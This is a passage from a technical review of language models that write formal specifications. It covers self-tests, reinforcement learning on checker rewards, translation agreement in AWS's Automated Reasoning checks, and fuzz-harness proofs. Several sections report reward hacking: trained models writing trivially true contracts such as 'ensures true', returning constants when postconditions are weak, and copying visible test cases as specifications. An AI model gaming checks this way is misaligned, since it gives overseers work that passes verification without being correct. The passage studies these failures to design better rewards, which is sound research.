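This method can miss a mistake that the language model repeats in everything it writes. In the VERINA experiment, a language model wrote the requirements, the examples, the specification and the program that supplied the expected outputs. If it misunderstands the description, all of them may contain the same mistake. For `sort_third`, a model might read "every third element" as the third, sixth and ninth, which are at positions 2, 5 and 8. Its program would then sort the elements at those positions, its examples would match the program's outputs, and a specification with the wrong meaning would pass every test.

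The results on VERINA show that a model's own tests do not repeat its misreadings often enough to be useless. Revising specifications to fit those tests raised the score on the benchmark's tests, which people had reviewed and the system could not see. The score could not have risen so much if the model's tests had mostly repeated its misreadings. A model can evidently get a logical formula wrong and still give the right output for a concrete list, perhaps because examples are easier to get right.

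But VERINA is a weak test of the objection, because it rewrote short or ambiguous descriptions to spell out the inputs, outputs and purpose, which left little to misread. Even so, Claude's final specifications failed on 13.4% of the tasks. Ye and colleagues do not report how many of these had passed all of Claude's own tests, which would show how often the specification and the tests shared a misreading. Qwen3-Coder-30B's score dropped from 27.0% to 20.9% when it revised its work with tests, possibly because a weaker model writes misleading tests, although the explanation Ye and colleagues give also fits the figures.

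The audit of CLEVER gives some evidence on the other side. In their second run, Sosso and colleagues gave the agents the benchmark's official examples and tests to make the intended reading clearer. Claude then wrote fewer specifications that were clearly wrong, but the number whose reading differed from the reference rose from 22 to 31. The official tests were correct but did not resolve these differences, which concern inputs that few people think to test. A model that has already settled on one reading is even less likely to write tests for them. An example confirmed by a user would settle at least one such case, and Ye and colleagues suggest that human feedback could replace the model-written program in future.

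## Can a checker's verdicts train a model to write better specifications?

A repair loop uses a checker's verdict to fix one specification, and the model may make the same mistake on the next input. Reinforcement learning uses the verdicts to change the model itself. The model writes several specifications for one input, and the checker scores each of them. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each score only with the others for the same input. If specification i has the score rᵢ, its advantage is

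Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes the model more likely to write specifications with a positive advantage and less likely to write those with a negative one. If all the scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Training requires the checker, but the trained model can write specifications without it.

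Two methods from 2018 put logic into the training objective more directly. Semantic loss computes the probability that a network's outputs satisfy a given formula and penalizes the network by the negative logarithm of that probability. For example, if a network gives *moving* a probability of 0.9 and *closed* an independent probability of 0.6, its outputs violate moving → closed with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so the penalty is −log 0.64. DeepProbLog makes networks part of a logic program and trains them through the program's inferences. It can teach a network to read handwritten digits from pairs labeled only with their sum. Both methods also work during training, although Quansah and Bonnah list them among methods that apply logic at inference time. In both, people write the formula beforehand, and training follows a gradient through it. When a model writes specifications, the formula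 is the output, and the checker's verdict is a score with no gradient. Any checker can therefore supply the reward, but the model learns only from the specifications it writes.

### A reward with no term for meaning

The translator in NeuroNL2LTL first learned from 180,000 requirements with reference translations, and then went through 10,000 steps of GRPO. For each text s that it wrote, the reward was

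R(s) = α·[s parses] + β·[the formula is satisfiable and non-trivial] − γ·(repair cost).

Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The repair cost is the number of edits the repair module made, and α, β and γ are weights. No term compares the formula with the requirement, so the reversed lift formula G(closed → moving) gets the same reward as the correct one. A model that answered every requirement with F moving would get the maximum reward.

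But without this stage, the share of formulas equivalent to the reference falls from 27.8% to 18.2%. The first row of the table is the product of the paper's three pass rates, and the last row is the second row divided by the first.

| | Without reinforcement learning | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Well formed, satisfiable and non-trivial | 73.2% | 86.5% |
| Equivalent to the reference | 18.2% | 27.8% |
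| Equivalent, as a share of those that pass | 24.9% | 32.1% |

Part of the gain comes from more formulas passing, since some of the additional ones are right. If these were right as often as the earlier ones (24.9%), equivalence would have risen to 21.5% (24.9% of 86.5%), accounting for about a third of the gain. The additional formulas could explain the whole gain only if 72% of them were right, almost three times the earlier rate. So the model probably also improved on requirements for which its formulas already passed.

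Training on a checker's verdicts could make specifications more accurate if malformed and contradictory formulas tend to come from the same confusion as wrong ones. If the model divides its probability between one coherent reading of a requirement and several muddled ones, penalizing the muddled ones moves probability to the coherent reading, which is more likely to be right. The reward could then lead to formulas that match the requirements more often, even though it doesn't measure whether they match, but only because supervised training had already made the right formula fairly likely.

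The experiment does not control for the extra training. The full system trained for 10,000 more steps than the version without reinforcement learning, and Quansah and Bonnah report no run that used those steps for something else. Suitable controls would have been further supervised training or the same reinforcement learning with random rewards. The second would show how much of the gain depends on the verdicts. Quansah and Bonnah also say that reinforcement learning contributes more than any other component, but removing the intermediate language lowered performance more (by 11.1 points, compared with 9.6).

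### Why acceptance alone favours `ensures true`

NeuroNL2LTL's reward at least excludes trivial formulas, unlike a reward that depends only on whether a program verifier accepts a contract. Suppose a model writes two contracts for a function that returns the largest number in a list. Contract A requires that the result be in the list and that no element exceed it. Contract B is `ensures true`. The reward is 1 if Dafny accepts the annotated program and 0 otherwise.

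Dafny can prove contract A only if the model also writes suitable loop invariants. If the model omits one, A scores 0 and B scores 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are −1 for A and +1 for B, and training moves probability from A to B. If the invariants are good enough, both contracts score 1, both advantages are zero, and the probabilities don't change. Since no outcome raises A's probability, the model drifts towards B.

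Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, observed this drift. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to annotate Dafny programs, first by imitating 3,000 examples and then by reinforcement learning on 4,500 more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the reference contracts, and Dafny had accepted them. One version of the reward gave points only for valid syntax and acceptance. Another added points for a contract at least as strong as the reference. To check strength, Dafny tries to prove two implications:

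- The reference precondition implies the new precondition, so the new contract allows at least the same inputs.
- For every input that the reference allows, the new postcondition implies the reference postcondition.

The second implication is safe only if Dafny also accepts the program, because a postcondition that can never hold implies every other postcondition. The table gives results on 512 programs kept out of training. The last column is the fourth divided by the third.

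| Model | Training | Accepted by Dafny | At least as strong as the reference | Strong, as a share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Imitation only | 33.6% | 18.0% | 54% |
| 0.5B | Reward for acceptance | 92.8% | 20.7% | 22% |
| 0.5B | Reward for strength added | 65.8% | 30.1% | 46% |
| 14B | Imitation only | 62.9% | 34.2% | 54% |
| 14B | Reward for acceptance | 92.6% | 37.3% | 40% |
| 14B | Reward for strength added | 85.9% | 55.3% | 64% |

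When trained with the reward for acceptance, the smallest model passed as often as one 28 times its size, but its contracts were strong only about half as often. The models learned to leave out clauses that Dafny might fail to prove and to add ones that are always true. One contract for a board game included `ensures 500 <= 5000` and `ensures "abc" == "abc"`. Another required every element of a list to be a number "or true".

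In a less obvious case, a method finds a princess, marked `p`, in a square grid. The reference specification requires that the grid contain a `p` and guarantees that the returned position holds one. The model trained on acceptance wrote a specification that guarantees only that both coordinates lie between −1 and the size of the grid. The model trained on strength wrote one that also covers grids without a princess, for which the method returns (−1, −1). Yan and colleagues present this specification as strictly stronger than the reference, but as printed it allows a result such as (−1, 3), because neither of its clauses applies to that result.

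Weak contracts can also distort the training of models that write programs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* describes a model that was rewarded for writing code that met given contracts. The model's code returned a constant when the postcondition was too weak to rule this out, and called a helper function when the file contained one that already computed the answer. A model rewarded for writing specifications that a checker accepts would supply contracts with the same kind of weak postcondition.

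### Rewarding the rejection of wrong outputs

The reward for strength in Re:Form stops increasing once a contract is as strong as the reference, even if the reference is weak. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, instead reward a contract for the share of deliberately wrong outputs that it rejects. A language model proposes inputs, the program runs on them, and the language model then proposes a few wrong outputs for each input. A contract accepts an input x with an output y if

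Pre(x) → Post(x, y),

that is, if the precondition fails or the postcondition holds. Otherwise it rejects the pair. A precondition that excludes an input therefore accepts every wrong output for that input, so a model gains nothing by narrowing the inputs.

Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a method `Max` that returns the largest element of an array of natural numbers, or −1 if the array is empty. The weak contract requires a non-empty array and guarantees only that the result m is at least as large as every element. The stronger one has no precondition and also guarantees that m is in the array if the array is non-empty.

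| Input | Right output | Wrong output | Weak contract | Stronger contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14 | accepts | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 | accepts | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| [ ] | −1 | 99 | accepts | accepts |

The weak contract rejects one of the four outputs, and the stronger one rejects three. Adding a clause that requires −1 for an empty array would reject the fourth. Dafny can prove all three contracts, so a reward for acceptance would be the same for each.

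The full reward has four parts: 0.05 if the output contains Dafny code, 0.15 if the code compiles, 0.30 if Dafny proves it, and up to 0.50 for the share of wrong outputs the contract rejects. A contract can earn the last part only if Dafny has proved it. The weak contract for `Max` earns 0.625 and the stronger one 0.875.

Even this reward can favour `ensures true`, which would earn 0.50 every time. A contract that rejects every wrong output earns 1 if Dafny proves it and 0.20 if not, so it earns more than `ensures true` on average only if the proof succeeds more than 37.5% of the time. Huang and colleagues therefore give trivial contracts no reward. They also give no reward for contracts with unproved assumptions or for changes to the program. But a nearly trivial contract that rejects one wrong output in ten still earns 0.55, so some incentive to write weak contracts remains.

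Huang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, starting from the Re:Form models that had learned only by imitation. They compared it with these starting models and with reinforcement learning that used a Re:Form-style reward for matching the reference. The table shows the 7B results on 232 programs from DafnyCOMP, the benchmark of programs with several functions, which they did not use for training. Each model had eight attempts per program.

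| Training | Proved by Dafny | Wrong outputs rejected | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 11.21% | 21.35% | 6.47% |
| Re:Form-style reward | 14.22% | 19.98% | 7.76% |
| SpecRL | 16.81% | 27.00% | 9.05% |

The paper's reported gains over imitation, 50% for proofs and 26% for rejected wrong outputs, are relative. SpecRL raised the number of proved programs from 26 to 39. The share of wrong outputs rejected is higher than the share of programs proved, so the rejection figure evidently includes contracts that Dafny did not accept. With one attempt per program, SpecRL's 7B model had 10.4% of its programs proved, compared with 11.1% for the much larger GPT-5.1, but its contracts rejected more wrong outputs (24.3% against 19.6%).

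Huang and colleagues also removed parts of the reward for the 1.5B model. Removing the reward for rejecting wrong outputs lowered the share of wrong outputs rejected in one attempt from 22.2% to 19.1%, and fewer programs passed Dafny. The drop in passing programs is unsurprising on DafnyCOMP, where a weak contract can make a caller's proof fail. When the reward for a successful proof was removed instead, the share of wrong outputs rejected rose to 29.4%, but Dafny proved fewer programs than after imitation alone. A reward for rejection alone favours `ensures false`, which rejects every output.

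One of their examples shows how a reference can limit training. A method searches a list for an item with a given name and returns `found`. The reference requires some item to have that name if `found` is true, but it doesn't restrict the method when `found` is false. The reference rejects two of eight wrong outputs. The Re:Form-style model added that `found` must be true if the first item matches. This was enough for full reward, although the contract still accepted three wrong outputs in which the match came later. SpecRL's model wrote that `found` is true if and only if some item has the name, and its contract rejected all eight.

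Both methods, like SpecSyn, treat the existing program as correct.

### Training from a description

*AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write Lean specifications from descriptions in ordinary language. Lean, like Rocq, cannot always run a postcondition on an example, so the model also writes an executable version, which Lean runs on right and wrong outputs. Running this version is much faster than proving a statement about each example. The researchers could prove that the two versions agree for 99.2% of the trained models' specifications that the checks accepted.

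A specification receives a reward of 0.1 if it fails to compile, 0.2 if it fails a test, and 1 if it passes the tests and language-model judges approve it. It also receives 0.1 if it computes the answer instead of stating what makes an answer right. The table shows the share of specifications that passed in one attempt. The researchers' own test set uses the same kinds of checks as the reward, so VERINA, which has human-reviewed references, is the more independent test.

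| Model | AuXSpec's own test set | VERINA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B after imitation | 10.1% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after reinforcement learning | 58.6% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B after reinforcement learning | 65.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, without this training | 57.7% | 77.8% |

The judges were necessary. Wang and colleagues repeated the training of the 9B model without them, so that passing the tests was enough for full reward. The training prompts included the test cases, and the model began to restate those cases as the specification.

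| Training step | AuXSpec's own test set | VERINA, tests in the prompt | VERINA, no tests in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15.1% | 46.7% | 48.9% |
| 100 | 35.8% | 75.0% | 63.4% |
| 150 | 20.0% | 88.4% | 52.0% |

Between steps 50 and 150, the share of specifications that only computed or copied answers rose from 1.9% to 58.8%, while the training reward kept rising. The score on VERINA also kept rising when the model could see the tests, but fell when it couldn't. So a model can also game a reward based on examples, at least when it can see them. SpecRL's models see only the program, which makes this particular trick harder.

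A checker's verdicts can also be used to train a model by imitation, without reinforcement learning. Ye and colleagues recorded how VeriSpecGen repaired specifications after failed tests, and trained two Qwen models to imitate 343,827 examples from these records. The models' scores on VERINA rose by 62% and 106% in relative terms. Starting from the smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues' AuXSpec reached 54.2% with reinforcement learning, compared with 30.3% for Ye and colleagues' best version. The two studies also used different training data and prompts, but AuXSpec's own imitation stage had reached only 6.9%, so most of its gain came from the rewards.

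### New ability or greater reliability?

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's score by making it more consistent, without enabling it to solve anything new. Wang and colleagues tested for this by giving the 27B model up to 256 attempts at each of the 300 problems in their test set. After imitation alone, the model solved 257 problems at least once, but only 18.7% on a single attempt. After reinforcement learning, it solved 289 at least once, including 33 that the earlier model had never solved. Most of the improvement on a single attempt therefore came from greater reliability on problems the model could already solve, and some came from new ability.

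Yan and colleagues used a different test for new ability. They combined all the postconditions from 128 attempts by the imitation-trained 3B model, then used Dafny to check whether the reinforcement-trained model ever wrote anything that the combined postconditions did not imply. It did so for about 8% of programs. In one case, it specified the exact factor by which a method scales its input.

On unfamiliar programs, the gain was smaller, and the accepted contracts were no stronger than before. Yan and colleagues' 14B model had 14.0% of 300 DafnyCOMP programs accepted, up from 8.3% after imitation. The share of all 300 programs with contracts at least as strong as the reference rose from 4.7% to 7.7%. Among accepted programs, that share stayed at 55% to 57%, whereas it had risen on familiar programs.

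A model that had learned only to pass the checker would write specifications that fit faulty code. Yan and colleagues tested their model on six small programs with typical bugs or hidden assumptions. For an absolute-value function that returned negative numbers unchanged, the model wrote that the result must not be negative, and Dafny rejected the program. A faulty maximum function gave a similar result. Dafny rejected a third program partly because the specification itself contained an error, and for a fourth the model wrote a weaker postcondition, which passed. The two clear successes involve common textbook examples, so the model may have recognized them from earlier training.

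The rewards encode little knowledge of any domain outside programming. Of these systems, only NeuroNL2LTL was trained on engineering requirements, and its reward would not drop if a formula required a lift to move with its doors open. Whatever it learned about lifts or aircraft must have come from the technical text and reference translations it was trained on. AuXSpec's reward depends on the task, through the tests and the judges, but some errors still pass. Two of the researchers reviewed 100 specifications that had passed every check and found 10 wrong, all because of errors in the condition that defines valid inputs.

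## Does agreement between several translations make the result reliable?

A company checking a chatbot's answer against the company's rules has no reference specification for that answer and no time to write tests, but it can have several language models independently translate the answer into logic. A solver then compares the translations, and the system withholds its verdict if they differ. This exposes mistakes that vary between translations, but not a mistake that every model makes.

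### Comparing formulas and comparing verdicts

*Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a page in Amazon's AWS documentation, gives the example of a company that grants parental leave to full-time employees with more than 12 months of service. Suppose an employee says she has worked there for two years. One model translates this as `tenureMonths = 24`, while another copies the number without converting it to months and writes `tenureMonths = 2`. Each formula is well formed and satisfiable, so each would pass a check on its own, but the solver finds that they cannot both be true.

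An older method compares only the verdicts that follow from the translations. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) had a language model translate the premises and conclusion of a reasoning problem into first-order logic ten times. A theorem prover labelled each version True, False or Uncertain, and the most common label became the answer. The repeated attempts also protect against malformed translations, which made up 13% of GPT-4's output. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems*, a 2025 re-test, suggests that LINC benefits more than other methods from repeated attempts because of this protection.

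A vote on verdicts can hide a disagreement between translations. If one translation gives the employee 24 months of service and another gives her 20, but she is eligible under both, the vote is unanimous although at least one translation is wrong. Comparing the formulas reveals the error, but rejecting the result because they differ also means withholding a verdict that happened to be right.

Even before several translations are compared, translating a problem into logic makes a system answer True or False less often, but more accurately when it does. On 182 expert-written problems, LINC with GPT-4 was right in 93% of the cases where it answered True or False, compared with 81% when GPT-4 reasoned step by step in English. But LINC correctly identified only 60% of the True and False cases, compared with 75% for step-by-step reasoning. Olausson and colleagues attribute this pattern to information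 that the translation leaves out. From "when a person reads a book, that person gains knowledge" and "Harry read *Walden*", the prover cannot conclude that Harry gains knowledge unless a formula states that Harry is a person. When such a fact is missing, the prover usually returns Uncertain rather than a wrong True or False.

*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) used a single translation and had the model repair it using the solver's error messages. With GPT-4 on a similar set of problems, repair raised the share of translations that the solver could run from 79.9% to 85.8%. About 80% of the runnable translations led to the right answer, both before and after repair. The model could use the error messages to correct invalid logic, but not to check whether it had understood the problem.

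### From a policy document to a verdict

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), which compares the translations themselves. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes how it works. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues published a first version under the same title in 2025.

ARc begins with a policy document, such as an airline's refund rules. A language model works through the document in pieces, declaring typed variables with a plain-language description of each and writing rules over them for an SMT solver. If a rule is malformed, the model receives the error and tries again. ARc then combines the pieces and merges variables that appear to mean the same thing. One 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

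People can then check the rules. A linter, which looks for suspicious patterns, reports unused variables, contradictory rules and groups of rules that share no variables. The solver generates test scenarios from the rules. In the mortgage example of AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), the user says whether each scenario could really happen. No language model translates these scenarios, so if the rules allow an impossible one, the rules are wrong. When a question-and-answer test fails, the error may be in the rules or in the translation of the test. Users can also read the rules as English sentences generated from fixed templates, so they don't have to rely on a model's paraphrase.

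When the chatbot answers a question, three language models each translate the exchange into pairs of a premise P and a conclusion C. ARc gives each pair a confidence score, where k is the number of translations and ⊨ means "implies":

confidence(P, C) = (number of translations T with T ⊨ (P → C) and T ⊭ ¬P) / k.

The second condition prevents vacuous support, since a translation that rules out P would imply P → C for any C.

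Support can go in one direction only. Take the claim that a visitor with at least $50 can enter a park. If two models write the premise as `fund ≥ 50` and the third writes `fund = 50`, the first two translations imply the third, which therefore scores 3/3. The third doesn't imply the other two, which score 2/3. By default ARc requires 3/3, so it reports an ambiguous translation. Otherwise, the solver compares the pair with the policy's rules, M:

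| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Impossible | M contradicts P |
| Invalid | M and P together imply ¬C |
| Valid | M and P together imply C |
| Satisfiable | M and P together imply neither C nor ¬C |

Only a Valid result counts as approval, and it covers only what the models could translate. AWS's manual warns that if no variable records whether a doctor's note is genuine, a student's claim that they can hand in homework late because they have a fake note might pass.

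An and colleagues illustrate the process with park admission. A ticket costs $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and a 10% tax applies to the final expense. Visitors can also buy $1 credits for $0.60 each, in packs of five, and use them for up to half of the fee, but using credits reduces the senior discount to 25%. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough, and the chatbot answers no. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, both 2025 models, accepted this answer. It is correct if the senior uses no credits, because the visit then costs $35.75. With 15 credits, the visit costs $35.34, so the senior has enough. ARc returns Satisfiable and shows both cases.

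All three translations of the chatbot's answer agreed, but this doesn't show that ARc translated the policy correctly. The verdict also depends on the policy's tax rule, and ARc translates the policy only once. The figure of $35.34 assumes that the tax applies to what the visitor spends. If it applies to the admission fee before credits, the visit costs $35.94 and the chatbot is right.

### What agreement adds

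For their main experiment, An and colleagues used questions about 59 documents from ConditionalQA, a dataset in which many answers hold only under stated conditions. They took 377 correct answers from the dataset and produced most of the 186 wrong ones mechanically, by removing conditions, reversing claims or merging contradictory conditions. Each system judged all 563 items three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions, and ARc did so using rules that nobody had vetted.

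In the table, precision is the share of approved answers that were right, and recall is the share of right answers that the system approved. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that either approved a right answer or did not approve a wrong one. An and colleagues define soundness as one minus the share of all decisions that were wrong approvals. The judges are language models that read the document and assess the answer without a solver. The single judges used Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. SelfCheckGPT looks for inconsistencies between several sampled responses. The last row follows from the definitions.

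| System | Soundness | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, 3 of 3 translations agree | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% | 42.4% | 169 | 10 |
| ARc, 2 of 3 agree | 99.2% | 93.2% | 16.9% | 43.5% | 191 | 14 |
| ARc, one translation | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% | 50.2% | 317 | 27 |
| Three judges, all agree | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% | 52.9% | 366 | 30 |
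| One judge | 97.9% | 92.0% | 35.4% | 54.6% | 400 | 35 |
| One judge, extended thinking | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% | 67.0% | 622 | 49 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 93.0% | 89.2% | 86.3% | 83.8% | 976 | 118 |
| LINC | 99.9% | 98.7% | 6.6% | 37.4% | 75 | 1 |
| Logic-LM | 98.0% | 86.4% | 18.6% | 43.5% | 210 | 33 |
| Approving nothing | 100% | – | 0% | 33.0% | 0 | 0 |

A system that approves nothing has perfect soundness, because

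soundness = 1 − (share approved) × (1 − precision).

When ARc required full agreement between translations, it approved 10.6% of the answers, and 5.6% of those approvals were wrong, so wrong approvals made up 0.6% of all decisions. A system can therefore raise its soundness by approving more accurately or by approving fewer answers. Even a system that approved every answer would have a soundness of 67% on this test.

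Compared with a single judge, ARc with one translation made fewer wrong approvals (27 instead of 35) but also fewer right ones (317 instead of 400), and its precision was almost the same. Translating and solving made the system more cautious without making its approvals noticeably more reliable. Some of this caution probably comes from the rules. In a separate test on slightly fewer items, three judges also approved fewer right answers when they saw ARc's rules instead of the document, with recall falling from 29.0% to 24.7%. Their precision rose from 92.1% to 93.5% without a solver.

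Requiring three translations to agree reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10 and right ones from 317 to 169, a loss of about nine right approvals for each wrong one avoided. Some of the improvement would have come from any cut of this size. If ARc had kept 179 of its 344 single-translation approvals at random, about 14 would have been wrong and soundness would have been 99.2%. Requiring agreement therefore avoided only about four more wrong approvals than a random cut would have. The three judges would also have reached 99.2% soundness if they had discarded approvals at random until 179 were left.

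These counts are too small for a precise comparison. Each item appears three times, so the ten wrong approvals may come from as few as four items.

An and colleagues aimed for 99% soundness, which only ARc with agreement and LINC reached. Only one in 76 of LINC's approvals was wrong, the best precision in the table, but LINC failed to formalize 696 of the 1,689 cases. Logic-LM failed on 1,149, and ARc with full agreement failed on five. LINC and Logic-LM have to translate the background text again for each question, and Olausson and colleagues had warned in 2023 that long passages would be harder for LINC. So ARc's clearest advantage over these two systems is that it prepares the policy in advance.

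Amazon sells the service and employs almost all of the researchers, although the paper declares no competing interests. The extended dataset isn't public, so outsiders can't repeat the test. An and colleagues acknowledge that mechanically made errors may not resemble the ones chatbots make. A removed condition or a reversed claim may be easier for a solver to detect than a subtle misstatement.

### The advertised 99%

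AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". In the table, ARc with full agreement has an accuracy of 42.4% and detects 14.9% of the correct responses. The announcement doesn't define accuracy, but its figure matches what An and colleagues call soundness.

The 962 right answers that ARc did not approve count as errors in the accuracy figure but do not affect soundness. A system that approved every answer would have had an accuracy of 67%, which is higher than ARc's. Customers who take the advertisement to mean that the service recognizes 99% of correct answers will be badly misled.

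### Vetting the rules and revising the answers

An and colleagues also had people vet the rules for one policy, Ryanair's refund terms, and tested ARc on 62 items before and after the vetting.

| | Soundness | Recall | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before vetting | 96.8% | 25.0% | 11 of 44 | 2 of 18 |
| After vetting | 100% | 45.5% | 20 of 44 | 0 of 18 |

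A stricter threshold raises soundness but lowers recall, whereas vetting improved both. Vetting revealed, for example, a conflict between a general rule and an exception in another part of the document. Passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, but passengers whom the airline refuses to board do get one. The automatic translation had turned both into unconditional rules, so ARc returned Impossible for anyone denied boarding. Other problems needed a human decision. For example, the policy offers a refund for a delay of at least five hours but is unclear about whether passengers who flew anyway can claim it.

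Vetting a single policy took several hours of work, and only about a third of the test items were new to the people who did it. None of the 18 wrong answers in the test was approved, but with so few wrong answers, the true rate of approving them could still be as high as about 15%.

AWS has since automated part of this work. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes one procedure that changes a policy until it passes the customer's tests and another that rewrites variable descriptions to make ambiguous translations rarer. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* also recommends clarifying the descriptions before lowering the threshold. A description can include, for instance, an instruction to convert years into months or to write 5% as 0.05. But a description with the wrong conversion would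 lead all the models to the same wrong value, with a confidence of 3/3. A person still has to approve the result, as in AWS Greenlight, a newer service for controlling AI agents described in Pogorelec's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026).

The verdicts can also help a chatbot improve its answers. On vetted policies from six businesses, a language model revised its answers using ARc's feedback, and the share that ARc judged valid rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds. Most of the gain came from answers that had been true only under some conditions. In the park example, the chatbot could add that $35.40 is too little for a visitor who doesn't use credits. When the translations had disagreed, only 24.6% of answers became valid within five rounds, compared with 68.8% of Satisfiable answers.

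ARc judged the revised answers itself, so the rise to 46% doesn't show how many were right. In a test on the ConditionalQA questions, the share of answers ARc approved rose from 10.5% to 23.6% after up to ten rounds, but three separate language-model judges rejected roughly two in five of the answers it finally approved. That is weak evidence against ARc, because the three judges had also failed to approve two thirds of the right answers in the main experiment. Human labels are more informative, though they cover only 14 questions that the documents cannot answer. ARc ended up approving an answer to one of these, the three judges approved answers to nine, and three more lenient systems approved answers to all 14.

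### When the translators share a misreading

If wrong approvals came only from independent translation errors, requiring the translations to agree would almost eliminate them. With one translation, ARc approved 4.8% of the wrong answers. Three independent translations would all lead to approval in about 0.01% of cases (0.048³), which is fewer than one of the 558 decisions about wrong answers. But ten wrong approvals remained when agreement was required, so they must have causes that the translations share, such as a common misreading or a mistake in the policy's rules, which is not a translation error. The results do not show how many came from each.

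Agreement between methods that fail in different ways is stronger evidence than agreement between similar ones, so adding more translators of the same kind would help little. Olausson and colleagues compared pairs of methods on the problems that at least one of the two got wrong, and measured the share on which both gave the same wrong answer. This share was 0.52 to 0.56 among three ways of having GPT-4 answer without a prover, but only 0.14 to 0.22 between each of these and LINC, which translates the problem into logic and passes it to a prover.

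Different methods can still fail on the same problem when its text is unclear or wrong. LINC and step-by-step reasoning both failed on 21 problems, 16 of which were ambiguous or wrongly stated.

Other systems try to make the comparison more varied. In *Instantiation-Based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, Raza and Milic-Frayling have a model produce concrete instances of a problem, and a solver checks the general formula against them. They report near-perfect precision on the cases that pass this check. *SymDiag* (2026) encodes each step of a model's reasoning in two ways and flags steps where the encodings are incompatible. According to *FOL-Proof* (2026), several systems translate the formula back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original text. This may miss an ambiguity, because the back-translation can repeat the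 ambiguous wording and so match the original whichever reading the formula encodes.

### The case for abstention

An and colleagues defend low recall by arguing that approving a wrong answer can do much more harm than withholding approval from a right one. If a chatbot wrongly tells customers that they qualify for an interest-free loan, the company may face legal claims. If ARc withholds approval from a right answer, the chatbot can revise it or pass the question to an employee. They also say that their customers, who run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day, want to know how likely a request is to get a wrong approval, which soundness measures. An employee who sees an approved answer instead needs to know the precision, which is the share of approved answers that are right. In the main experiment, about one approved answer in 18 was wrong.

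Both figures depend on how often the chatbot is right, which in the experiment was two thirds of the time. If a chatbot were right 95% of the time and ARc approved right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, ARc's precision would rise from 94.4% to about 99.4%. But ARc would approve only about 143 of every 1,000 answers, and about 808 of the 857 it didn't approve would be right.

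The usefulness of abstention therefore depends on what happens to the withheld answers. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026), an outside review, calls the deliberate loss of recall a significant pitfall and notes that complex policies also require a large initial investment in vetting. For loan decisions or medical rules, where an employee would otherwise check every answer, automatically approving even a seventh of the correct ones saves work. A shop that wants its chatbot to answer routine questions without staff would gain little. Vetting and revision help, but even on the six businesses' vetted policies, more than half of the answers remained unapproved after three rounds.

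## What ties specifications to reality in large projects?

A language model that writes proofs doesn't need to be reliable, because a proof assistant rejects every invalid one. Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025) that this could make formal verification cheap enough for much more software. In the autumn of 2026, several companies published machine-written proofs, some millions of lines long. Nobody has to read these proofs, but people do have to trust the statement each one establishes and the model of the machine or protocol that the statement refers to. Recent projects differ mainly in where they get the statement and the model, and how they test them.

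### From fuzz tests to theorems

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic and Theorem, a company that builds AI for program verification, took the statements to prove from existing tests in OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. To fuzz a library, developers write a harness, a short program that passes arbitrary bytes to the library. A fuzzer runs the harness on a huge number of generated inputs and reports any that make it crash.

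A harness already implies a requirement, which is that no input should crash it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the formal version. If P is a harness compiled together with its library, the theorem is roughly:

for every input b smaller than 64 MB, P run on b exits normally.

"Normally" rules out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions. Claude proved this for 239 harnesses within a few weeks, and the small kernel of the Rocq proof assistant checked the proofs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the proofs' total length at about 180 million lines.

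Only P changes from one theorem to the next, so a reviewer has to understand the form only once. The requirement also comes from outside the proving process, because developers had written the harnesses for fuzzing and, according to OpenNET, these were converted into formal statements automatically. This limits the drift towards weak contracts seen in VeriGen-C.

How much the theorem guarantees depends on what the harness asserts. If the harness compresses the input, decompresses the result and asserts that it equals the original, the theorem also covers this round trip. Without that assertion, a decompressor that always returns an empty file satisfies the theorem.

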